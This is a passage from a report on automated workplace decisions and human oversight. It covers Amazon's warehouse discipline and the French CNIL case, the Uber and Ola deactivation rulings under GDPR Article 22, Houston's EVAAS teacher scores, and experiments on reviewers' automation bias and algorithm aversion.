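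Amazon's leave system could lead by default to dismissal, not only to warnings. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021) reports that when the company offered flexible leave during the pandemic, the leave system jammed and sent workers a "blizzard" of notices that they had abandoned their jobs. Human resources staff rushed to save those jobs. They had the authority to reverse the result and evidently wanted to use it, but the process was already under way, and some workers were fired by mistake.

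Reuters' figures on warehouse discipline come from a lawyer for Amazon and cover the year to April 2020. "Disciplines" include warnings, suspensions and firings for any reason, not just those related to productivity.

| Warehouse | Disciplines in the year | Approximate workforce | Disciplines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | More than 15,000 | 4,200 | 3.6 |
| Staten Island, New York | More than 13,000 | 5,300 | 2.5 |
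| North Haven, Connecticut | More than 5,000 | 4,800 | 1.0 |

The ratios are rough, since two of the workforce figures date from December 2020 and many more people work at a warehouse over a year than at any one time. The gap between Robbinsville and North Haven is still large enough to suggest that discipline depended on more than a uniform rule. Differences in local managers, targets or kinds of work may each explain part of it. The number of disciplines alone would not have ruled out careful review. At half an hour each, reviewing 13,000 disciplines would take 6,500 hours a year, or three to four full-time jobs in a warehouse of 5,300 people, although managers would also have had to check the flags that did not lead to discipline.

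Some notices were for very small lapses. A New Jersey worker was reprimanded at 2:57 a.m. for six minutes off task during the same shift. A New York worker was written up for four errors in a week with more than 15,800 correct picks, or about one error in 4,000. These notices came from a set of more than 600 that Amazon gave the labour board, and Reuters could not tell whether they were typical.

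Amazon told Reuters that such write-ups did not reflect its current policies, and that in June 2021 it had begun averaging time off task over a longer, unspecified period before managers approached a worker. It also acknowledged that some managers had wrongly used discipline instead of coaching. It said that less than a quarter of its feedback to workers concerns improvement, and that most of that is about attendance. Reuters could not verify those figures.

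Discipline that starts with a person can be just as harsh. In Connecticut, a manager confronted a dock worker, Roshawn Heslop, about leaving his post and doubted his explanation that he had gone to fetch a tool. Heslop swore, and the manager emailed human resources three times to press for discipline, which the company eventually imposed. But Heslop or a court could identify who made that decision and question them about it.

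### Flex drivers

Amazon also uses drivers who deliver parcels in their own cars through an app called Flex. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Amazon had dismissed some of them by automated email. Amazon responded that the complaints did not represent most drivers' experience, and the AI Incident Database still lists the firings as alleged. If the drivers' accounts are right, they had even less protection than the warehouse workers, because a warehouse manager could ask about a gap before a warning went out, while a driver dismissed by email could explain a late parcel only on appeal.

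### The French decision and the appeal

In December 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, €32 million. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), the CNIL accepts that Amazon's business could justify using scanners, but objects to three indicators the company derived from them and to its storing every worker's data and statistics for 31 days. The fine also covered video surveillance and a failure to inform temporary workers properly.

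Amazon called the conclusions "factually incorrect", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). SecurityWeek reports that the company nevertheless promised to switch off the signal for fast scanning and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30.

It also appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports that on 23 December 2025 the court ruled all three indicators lawful but upheld the objection to the 31 days, and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasoning.

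| Indicator | Trigger, according to the CNIL | The CNIL's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | A worker storing items scans one less than 1.25 seconds after the last | It monitors storage work to the second | It helps to find handling errors and does not dictate how fast anyone works |
| "Idle time" | The scanner is inactive for ten minutes or more | Workers may have to justify any interruption | It picks up only long gaps, and only during certain tasks |
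| "Latency under ten minutes" | The scanner is inactive for one to ten minutes | Workers may have to justify even very short pauses | It covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

The last row explains some of the disagreement. The court assessed an indicator that checks whether people return from breaks on time, which is far less intrusive than one that catches any pause of a minute or more.

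The ruling allows an employer to flag a ten-minute gap but does not settle what a manager may do about it, because none of the breaches concerned who decides on discipline. The court defended the fast-scanning indicator because it is used to find and correct errors. That reasoning is a better fit for a flag that prompts someone to check than for one that triggers a warning.

Amazon used the 31 days of stored data to assess employees every week, and the CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough for that. With only totals, an employer would find it harder to discipline someone over accumulated six-minute gaps, but a worker would also find it harder to contest a warning. The Staten Island worker recovered an hour and 12 minutes only because the manager had a minute-by-minute list. The court objected to storing all the indicators for everyone without distinction, so an employer could probably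 keep the detailed record behind a particular warning for as long as the worker can contest it, and delete the rest much sooner.

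## Uber: drivers deactivated after fraud flags

The French ruling on Amazon left open who should decide on discipline, but the privacy law it applied, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also restricts decisions that software makes alone. In 2023, a Dutch court applied this restriction to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after fraud alerts and said that its employees had investigated each case.

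### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (quoted in full in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021). Though phrased as a right, Article 22 works as a ban with exceptions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions that it is nicknamed the Kafka provision.

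As under British law, a decision is solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities require that involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that a decision still counts as fully automated if employees merely rubber-stamp what a system proposes. Otherwise an employer could avoid the ban by having someone press a button to approve each decision. However, *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the ban.

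A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a contract. An effect can be similarly significant without changing the person's legal position if it matters about as much to them, as when recruitment software rejects an applicant without human intervention. The article protects anyone whose data a company processes, so the Uber drivers did not have to prove that they were employees.

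Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of an insurance customer who can phone the company and ask a human to reconsider. Article 22 therefore sometimes allows a system to act first and a person to look at the case afterwards.

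Article 15 gives people a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The drivers needed this information to challenge the fraud accusations, and their claim to it depended on whether software alone had decided to deactivate them.

### How Uber closed an account

The case involved four drivers. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, supported the litigation, which took place in Amsterdam, where Uber has its Dutch company. Uber's account of the process, as the law firms BDK Advokati, in *Uber judgment*, and De Clercq summarise it, was as follows:

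1. Software called ERAF compared data about each driver with dozens of rules and sent out a signal when it detected possible fraud.
2. Uber's operational risk team investigated the signal. Its internal protocols required the employee to consider facts beyond those the software supplied before confirming or ruling out fraud.
3. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account.
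4. Uber told the driver that it had closed the account for fraud. The message described the decision as final and ruled out reactivation.

Requiring two people to agree is a strong safeguard if both review carefully and independently. If each independently clears 80% of the wrong signals, like the careful reviewer in the call-centre example, only 4% get past both. If each clears just 10%, like the hurried reviewer, 81% get through. If the second employee always adopts the first one's conclusion, the second check adds nothing. We can't tell from the rule alone which of these cases describes Uber's team.

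Two careful reviewers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same file. Suppose the software flags a driver for cancelling many trips, but he cancelled because the passengers asked him to. If they asked in person, the trip records won't contain the reason, and a third or fourth reviewer would miss it too unless someone asked the driver.

### The ruling that the appeal overturned

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of the process. Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, and according to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers had not contested this one. The court concluded that people had made the decisions and that the drivers had no right to information about the software's logic. At the time, Gellert and colleagues called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had made the decisions.

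According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the drivers' side complained that the 2021 rulings made workers prove that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation. This is hard to prove for a driver who receives a message about fraud, because the driver cannot observe the software or the risk team, while Uber has the records of both.

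A few weeks earlier, the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers in a separate case that is easy to confuse with this one. Uber had not appeared, so the court gave judgment by default, and the ruling is not evidence of what Uber's reviewers did. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) quotes Uber's explanation that it had not known about the case.

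### Three drivers and a fourth

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's account allows a comparison.

| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | Alleged fraud without specific details | Described the behaviour behind the deactivation |
| Contact before deactivation | The court saw no evidence of any | A personal interview |
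| Human involvement | Uber did not explain how people had influenced the decision | Sufficiently plausible |
| Article 22 | Uber breached it | No breach found |
| Information about the logic | Uber was wrong to refuse it | The driver did not show that Uber was wrong to refuse it |

For the three successful drivers, Uber said that its risk team in Krakow had investigated each signal by hand. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court noted that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Such cases would have shown that the result sometimes depended on more than the software's signal. The approval of two employees could not show that, just as the signature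 on the call-centre warning could not show who chose it.

Driver 3 went through the same kind of fraud check, but an Uber employee interviewed the driver before the deactivation. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court considered it plausible enough that a person had actually intervened. An interview is unusually good evidence of human involvement because the worker would know if it never happened and could contradict the employer.

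Still, the interview proves less than the court's conclusion might suggest, because an employee can conduct one by just reading out an accusation, noting the denial and closing the account. The published summaries do not indicate whether the interviewer could have kept the account open, or whether anything driver 3 said could have changed the outcome. Uber again benefited from the lack of a dispute, because the court might have asked more about the interview if driver 3 had claimed it was a formality.

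Because the court found that humans were involved, driver 3 also had no right to an explanation of the software. Metikoš (2023), in the case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises the court for limiting that right to solely automated decisions. Article 15 requires information "at least" in those cases, and Metikoš thinks this wording can also cover decisions in which an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role and a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. Metikoš has the better argument as far as workers' interests go, because a misleading fraud score can mislead even a conscientious interviewer. A real chance to answer a false accusation is probably worth more to a worker than a later description of the software, but there is no obvious reason why workers should have to choose between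 them.

According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber disputed the court's view of its reviewers, saying that the decisions were based on human review and concerned a few drivers between 2018 and 2020.

Online summaries of the judgment need some care. The court decided three linked cases that day, with register numbers ending in 793, 796 and 804. Metikoš's references place the unsuccessful driver in 793, while WageIndicator lists the deactivation case as 796. WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts the reasoning it describes and appears to come from the 2021 ruling. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, confirms that the appeal court overturned the earlier finding.

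### How much review is enough

After this judgment, an employer that says a person made the decision must be able to show what that person did. Dutch lawyers have discussed whether this is a new rule on the burden of proof. Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor's blog, lists one of the judgments with the note "partial reversal of the burden of proof?" The GDPR already requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the court may only have held Uber to an existing duty, though the practical result for the driver is much the same.

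*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) is pessimistic about what anyone can prove. It argues that the required level of human involvement remains unclear and that showing from outside that a human made a decision is "almost impossible". This is true of what went on in the reviewer's mind, but an employer can document a good deal of what the reviewer did. Uber could have recorded:

- which trip records each employee opened, and how long the investigation took;
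- whom the employee contacted and what they replied;
- the reasons each of the two employees gave before seeing the other's conclusion;
- how many signals the team rejected, and why.

No single record would be conclusive, since an employee can, for example, leave a file open during lunch. Together, though, the records would have done much to answer the court's questions.

It is less certain whether a thorough investigation would satisfy a court if nobody spoke to the driver. BDK Advokati concludes from the judgment that people must have a real opportunity to give their views before a company decides. The court's reported reasoning is less definite. The court criticised Uber both for not contacting the drivers and for not explaining how its reviewers had influenced the result, so a company with detailed reasons and a record of clearing flagged people might still persuade a court without an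 interview. In some fraud cases, a company may have good reasons not to reveal its evidence early. Those reasons rarely apply to a fall in productivity, where asking the employee takes little effort and reveals nothing the company needs to keep secret.

The court also did not set a minimum time for the review or a share of signals that reviewers should reject. Reviewers could easily meet such targets without properly reviewing the cases. The guidelines' requirements of authority and competence are harder to fake, but a court can apply them only if it learns what a particular employee was allowed to do. The EU's later laws on AI and platform work, and its highest court's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, address parts of the problem.

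### Trade secrets and the penalties

Uber also refused to explain its fraud software, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to evade detection and competitors could copy its methods. This argument has some merit, because if the software flagged drivers at their eleventh cancellation in a week, a driver who knew this could stop at ten.

Metikoš reports that the court found it neither necessary nor proportionate for Uber to withhold everything, because Uber could protect its secrets by giving partial information. The drivers were entitled to know which factors the software had considered and, at an aggregate level, how much weight each one carried. A driver could then learn, for example, that cancellations had counted heavily without learning the threshold, though he would still need his own data to check whether the software had counted them correctly. The EU's Court of Justice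 later took a similar approach in a 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. It held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the required information. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the penalties had reached €584,000 and would grow by €4,000 for each further day of delay, with no upper limit. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber had adequately explained its decision about another driver.

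After the appeal court's order, Uber supplied more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the factors and logic the software had used. It also argued again that people had made the decision. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving an insight into its business. The judge suspected this but did not make a finding, and the union that reports the remark supported one side in the case. Still, the dispute shows how an unproven claim of human review can delay an explanation. The drivers first asked a court for information about the software in a case decided in March 2021, and two of them were still waiting two and a half years later.

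### Smaller penalties, scores and pay

The linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, shows that Article 22 can apply to decisions less serious than dismissal. Ola's software automatically imposed financial penalties on drivers for rides it classified as invalid. In 2021, the District Court held that these penalties significantly affected drivers because they interfered with rights under the drivers' agreement with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decisions, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. According to Gellert and colleagues, no Dutch court had previously recognised such a right to an explanation.

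The same ruling was much less favourable to the drivers on Ola's other software. The court found they had not proved that their earnings profiles, the system that detected irregularities or the system that assigned trips significantly affected them. On appeal, the drivers also sought information about Ola's "fraud probability score", which estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Metikoš reports that the appeal court granted most of the requests in the three cases. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023), whose title misstates the decision, notes that Ola had to disclose the fraud scores and earnings profiles, and that these fed into automated decisions about work and pay. A driver with a high fraud score could therefore lose income without a warning, an account closure or any chance to give their side to a person.

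In a newer Dutch lawsuit, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries takes this argument further. Its summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (2026), alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides without human intervention. Economists the foundation hired from the consultancy Oxera made a preliminary estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. For Britain, the estimates are 66.7% and £5,337. These are the claimant's figures, and the Dutch estimate implies that about half the drivers did not lose out.

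This case may depend on different questions from the deactivations. Nobody could sensibly investigate every ride offer before the app sends it, so a symbolic reviewer is unlikely to be the main issue. Uber may argue that a single offer has too little effect on a driver, or that its contracts with drivers make automated pricing necessary. WIE International denies that any exception applies. If a court accepted the contract exception, Uber would still have to give a driver access to someone who could reconsider the result. That person would need to be able to examine months of offers and payments, because the harm the drivers allege is hard to see in any one ride.

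## Houston schools: teachers judged by a score they could not check

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District, which runs the city's public schools, used software-generated scores to appraise teachers and to justify ending their contracts. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats Houston as an example of accountability gone wrong because the district could not have fully explained the scores even if it had wanted to. The vendor kept the software secret from the district as well as the teachers. Uber, by contrast, presumably knew how its fraud software worked but would not tell its drivers. In 2017, a federal judge ruled that the Houston teachers could take a claim of unfair procedure to trial.

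### How EVAAS scored a teacher

The scores came from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS. A value-added model estimates how much a teacher contributed to her pupils' progress by comparing their test results with those expected from their earlier tests. Ranking teachers by raw results would favour those whose pupils were already ahead. SAS describes two versions. Where pupils take a test every year, the software checks whether a group has kept its position relative to other pupils in the state. Otherwise, it predicts each pupil's score from at least three earlier results and compares that with the actual score. Both versions attribute the difference to the teacher.

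An invented class of seven pupils, the smallest number for which Houston used a value-added score, illustrates the second version in simplified form.

| Pupil | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 51 | −11 |
| B | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| C | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| D | 48 | 46 | −2 |
| E | 71 | 65 | −6 |
| F | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| G | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Average | 52 | 48 | −4 |

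The class did four points worse than predicted. With so few pupils, a bad day for two or three of them could explain the gap, so the calculation divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Here the standard error is about 1.9 points, which gives a ratio of −2.1. Houston called this ratio the Teacher Gain Index and sorted it into five ratings, from "well above" (2 or more) to "well below" (under −2), which is the rating this teacher gets.

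Suppose someone entered pupil C's score as 46 instead of 52. With the correct score, the index would be −1.9 and the teacher would move up one rating. In a table this small, she could find the mistake by checking the pupil's test paper.

The real calculation is much harder to follow. The software treats every teacher as average until there is enough data to indicate otherwise, which pulls the scores of teachers with few pupils towards zero. It divides credit among teachers who share a class and allows for what pupils learned from earlier teachers. These features make the scores fairer, but the predictions depend on the results of thousands of other pupils, so nobody can work out a teacher's score from her own class's results alone.

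### Who decided

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston appraised teachers on their classroom practice, their professional conduct and their pupils' performance. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, pupils' performance made up half of the appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. Value-added scores were only part of that component. They made up no more than 20% of the 2015 appraisal, according to *EVAAS “Myth Busters”*, an information sheet by Battelle for Kids defending the system.

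People took every formal step toward a dismissal. An appraiser combined the measures into a rating, the superintendent recommended the dismissal, and the school board voted on it. Under Texas law, a teacher who fought the dismissal could present evidence and question witnesses before a hearing examiner, then address the board.

Appraisers had less control over the value-added score than over some other measures. Under Houston Independent School District's *Student Performance Guidebook* (2012), an appraiser could raise a teacher's rating by one level if her pupils had narrowly missed ambitious goals and the circumstances justified it. Appraisers had no direct role in calculating or assessing the value-added score, but they had to combine it with the other measures.

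In 2012, the district made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, which its monitoring system defined as an index of −2 or lower. Between 20% and 25% of these teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, so the score did not settle every case. But a principal who kept one of them made the district less likely to meet its goal, and the district evaluated principals on whether it met that goal.

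The teachers also alleged that the district made supervisors align classroom ratings with the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the judge found that the evidence left a genuine factual dispute. If the allegation was true, a poor classroom rating would have looked like independent confirmation of a poor score even though the rating had been made to match it.

The district said it never dismissed anyone solely because of a score, but the judge thought the record indicated otherwise. Four teachers had received letters in which the board accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for poor pupil progress "as reflected by value-added scores". The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had ended over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings, so no one tested their scores at a formal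 hearing.

The number of dismissals is uncertain. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) gives a figure of 221 in one year. Ravitch is a prominent critic of such scores, and the ruling contains no comparable number. When Courthouse News asked how many teachers the district had fired, a spokeswoman told it to file a public-information request.

### The claim that could go to trial

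The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and several teachers sued the school district in 2014. The district asked the judge, Stephen Smith, for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the important facts are not in real dispute and the law favours the party asking. In May 2017, Smith refused it for one claim and granted it for the others. He therefore made no final finding that the district had violated the Constitution, though he was clearly critical of its procedure.

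The surviving claim relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars states from taking someone's property without due process of law. Teachers with continuing contracts had a property interest in their jobs because the district could end those contracts only for good cause. Teachers on fixed terms had a property interest until the term ended. The federal appeals court for the region requires a school district to tell such teachers why it is dismissing them, in enough detail for them to show any error.

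Smith concluded that Houston's teachers could not check their scores. A mistyped number or a fault in the program could produce a wrong score, and the district accepted that mistakes happened. Yet it neither checked the scores it received from SAS nor paid anyone else to do so. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS* reports that Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, viewed the program code on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer. He could not reproduce the scores either.

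Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district had told teachers that to correct a score, SAS would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, the district would have to pay again, and other teachers' results might change. Smith was troubled that cost came before accuracy, but he was more concerned about the system's "house-of-cards fragility". If one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher needed the data behind every score to verify her own.

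Smith relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The controllers could learn about the laboratory's methods and question its director, but the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is routine, while academics still disagreed about how to measure effective teaching.

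The district argued that a hearing officer was free to give the score no weight. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

Smith did not require SAS to reveal its trade secrets. In his view, if secret scores were incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy was for the district to stop using them for such decisions. The Amsterdam appeal court, by contrast, ordered Uber to disclose part of its software's logic. Smith's remedy would protect a teacher from dismissal over a secret score, but she would learn nothing about how it was calculated.

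### The claims that failed and the settlement

The teachers lost their other three claims:

- They argued that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of effective teaching. The Constitution sets a low standard here, and Smith held that it allows governments to use "blunt tools" with only marginal results.
- They argued that the system was too vague to tell them how to avoid a bad rating. Smith held that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about what it measured. A rule can be definite and still be prone to error.
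- They argued that aligning classroom ratings with the scores denied them equal protection of the law. Smith did not see how this practice classified teachers into groups, and the scores had already passed the test of rationality.

On this reasoning, a school district may use a crude measure to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers can check that the district calculated it correctly.

The case settled before trial. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that in October 2017 the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers based on "unverifiable" value-added scores. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge her score. The district also agreed to set up a panel that includes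 teachers to advise on appraisals.

The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the settlement did not stop it from using test results in other ways. It waived the pupil-performance component for all teachers in 2017–18 but counted it again the following year where ratings were available (Houston Independent School District, 2020).

### How much the scores revealed about teaching

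Without the scores, the district would have had to rely more on classroom observation, which also has weaknesses. Supervisors in other jobs often disagree about the same employee, and school observers probably do too. Houston promised each teacher at least four observations a year, a small sample of her lessons. The district argued in its guidebook that appraisals are more accurate when they combine observations with data on pupils' learning.

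There is also evidence that value-added scores partly reflect how much teachers help their pupils. Rothstein, who testified for the teachers, agreed under questioning that a teacher's EVAAS score correlates with her effect on pupils' test results. According to Battelle for Kids, data from another state showed that about half of the teachers rated ineffective over three years were still rated ineffective three years later. In Houston, about 26% of teachers fell into either the highest or the lowest category in a given year. If half of those were in the lowest, only about 13% of the teachers rated ineffective would get that rating again by chance. But half of the ineffective teachers in the other state's data no longer had that rating, either because they had improved or because the first rating had been wrong.

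Cullen, Koedel and Parsons (2021) found in *The Compositional Effect of Rigorous Teacher Evaluation on Workforce Quality* that after the new system began, turnover rose among the least effective teachers and fell among the most effective, relative to those in the middle. The district wanted this result, but a change in averages cannot show that any particular dismissal was right.

The case against the scores is strongest when they are used to judge individual teachers. The National Education Policy Center published the scores of a teacher Houston had dismissed partly because of them. In one year, her science score fell from +2.4 to −3.5 while her mathematics score rose from −2.0 to +0.7. A critic chose this example, so it may be extreme. But Rothstein found that a different value-added model ranked teachers quite differently when applied to Houston's data. Teachers of pupils who were learning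 English tended to score lower, and the data could not show whether they taught less well or the model was biased against them. The district said it adjusted scores for pupils who moved from Spanish to English tests.

*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) identifies an assumption that no such adjustment removes, namely that changes in test scores are a reasonable proxy for effective teaching. A teacher who spends a month on material the test leaves out may teach it very well and get no credit for it in the score.

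The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Methodology, Research & Statewide Data* notes that SAS's methodology has been public since 1998 and has been peer reviewed. This helps to answer doubts about the model in general, but a teacher cannot use it to check whether the software used the right test result for pupil C.

### Accepting, ignoring or judging a score

Suppose an appraiser has watched the invented teacher four times and thinks she teaches well, but the teacher's score is −2.1. The appraiser can accept the score and mark her down, or trust the observations and ignore the score. The appraiser cannot judge whether the score is right without each pupil's data and some way to repeat the calculation. The superintendent, the hearing examiner and the board have the same problem. The call-centre manager is much better placed to judge a flag, because she can listen to the calls behind it.

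A wrong EVAAS score looks the same as a right one. The information sheet defending EVAAS compares it to an iPhone, which people can use without knowing how to build one, but a phone's owner can usually tell when it stops working. A better argument for relying on scores people cannot examine is that a decision-maker can give them the weight their track record deserves. If the board knew that a fifth of the lowest ratings were wrong, it could sensibly refuse to dismiss anyone on that evidence alone. A teacher at a hearing would still need to know whether her own rating was one of the wrong ones.

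An employer could use a simpler measure that anyone can check, but its scores can be less accurate. In an example from SAS, ten pupils gain an average of 5.8 points. When four of their twenty test results are missing, two simple ways of calculating the average gain give 4.0 and 9.6, while the EVAAS method still gives about 5.8. An employer may have good reason to prefer the complicated method, but it should then also pay for someone to verify the results.

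Checking a score does not require every appraiser to learn statistics, just as the air traffic controllers did not need to understand chemistry to have another laboratory test the sample. For a teacher, the equivalent would be an independent analyst with the full data and a working copy of the program. Rothstein's attempt suggests that looking at the code is not enough. The teacher would also need to see her own pupils' predicted and actual results, and the district would need a way to correct a score.

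Checks on the whole system can find errors that no teacher could prove from her own class. Battelle for Kids' *Value-Added Growth*, a set of training slides for Houston's staff, describes how the district and SAS found that a 2011 test may have left high-achieving pupils too little room to improve. The district recalculated bonuses for the 32 teachers who might have lost out. Such a check would probably miss a single mistyped result, so teachers also need a way to check their own scores.

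The Houston teachers could demand such a check only because they worked for a public employer. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts what the state does, so a worker at a private call centre or warehouse could not bring the same claim. Even public employees need a legally protected interest, and a Tennessee court held in 2016 that teachers had none in their performance bonuses. Smith's ruling also came from one trial-level judge in a case that settled, so other courts do not have to follow it. A private employee who wants to see the basis of a score has to rely on her contract, a union agreement or newer laws, such as those in the European Union and California.

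## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI recommendations

Houston's appraisers could not have corrected a wrong score, because they had no way to check one. Most reviewers can at least open the file behind a recommendation. Researchers have tested what reviewers do with that information, usually in recruitment, where it is easy to show many people the same applications. Reviewers can err by accepting a wrong recommendation, which is the danger of automation bias, or by rejecting a correct one, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The careful reviewer in the call-centre example makes few errors of either kind, clearing 80% of the wrong flags and keeping 95% of the correct ones.

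### Biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the applicants were equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected him had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority. Participants had no advice in the first round, but in later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some biased.

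| Advice, for well-paid jobs | Chance that white applicants got the majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 25% |
| Both white applicants and neither of the others | 90% |
| Neither white applicant and both of the others | 9% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended no white applicants for well-paid jobs.

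The experiment is better evidence that people defer to AI than that they miss its errors. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and the researchers had to discard 345 of 2,300 rounds because someone had picked the unqualified applicant. Still, the equal qualifications make the result more troubling for employers in one respect, because each choice was defensible by itself and the researchers could see the discrimination only by counting hundreds of choices. A manager who reviews one flag at a time could not detect such a bias, however carefully she read the file.

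*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The human resources staff chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it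 could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. When either AI strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation, and on average they earned no more than those who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

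The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. Participants thus lost the benefit of the AI's accuracy by rejecting its advice too often, but still followed it enough to pick up its bias. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

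### Less checking of better systems

People may check software less as it improves, whereas the table of flags earlier in this report held the reviewer's care constant. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a formal explanation. In simplified form, suppose a reviewer loses 1 point for a wrong decision and C points for checking a case, and that checking always reveals the truth. If she thinks a recommendation has a probability p of being wrong, checking is worthwhile for her only when p is greater than C.

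Suppose C is 0.2. With a system that is right 75% of the time, p is 0.25, which is more than C, so she checks every case and gets them all right. With a system that is right 85% of the time, p is 0.15, so she accepts every recommendation and 15% of decisions are wrong, which is worse than with the less accurate system. If her employer made errors twice as bad for her, she would start checking again, because twice 0.15 is 0.3, which is more than 0.2.

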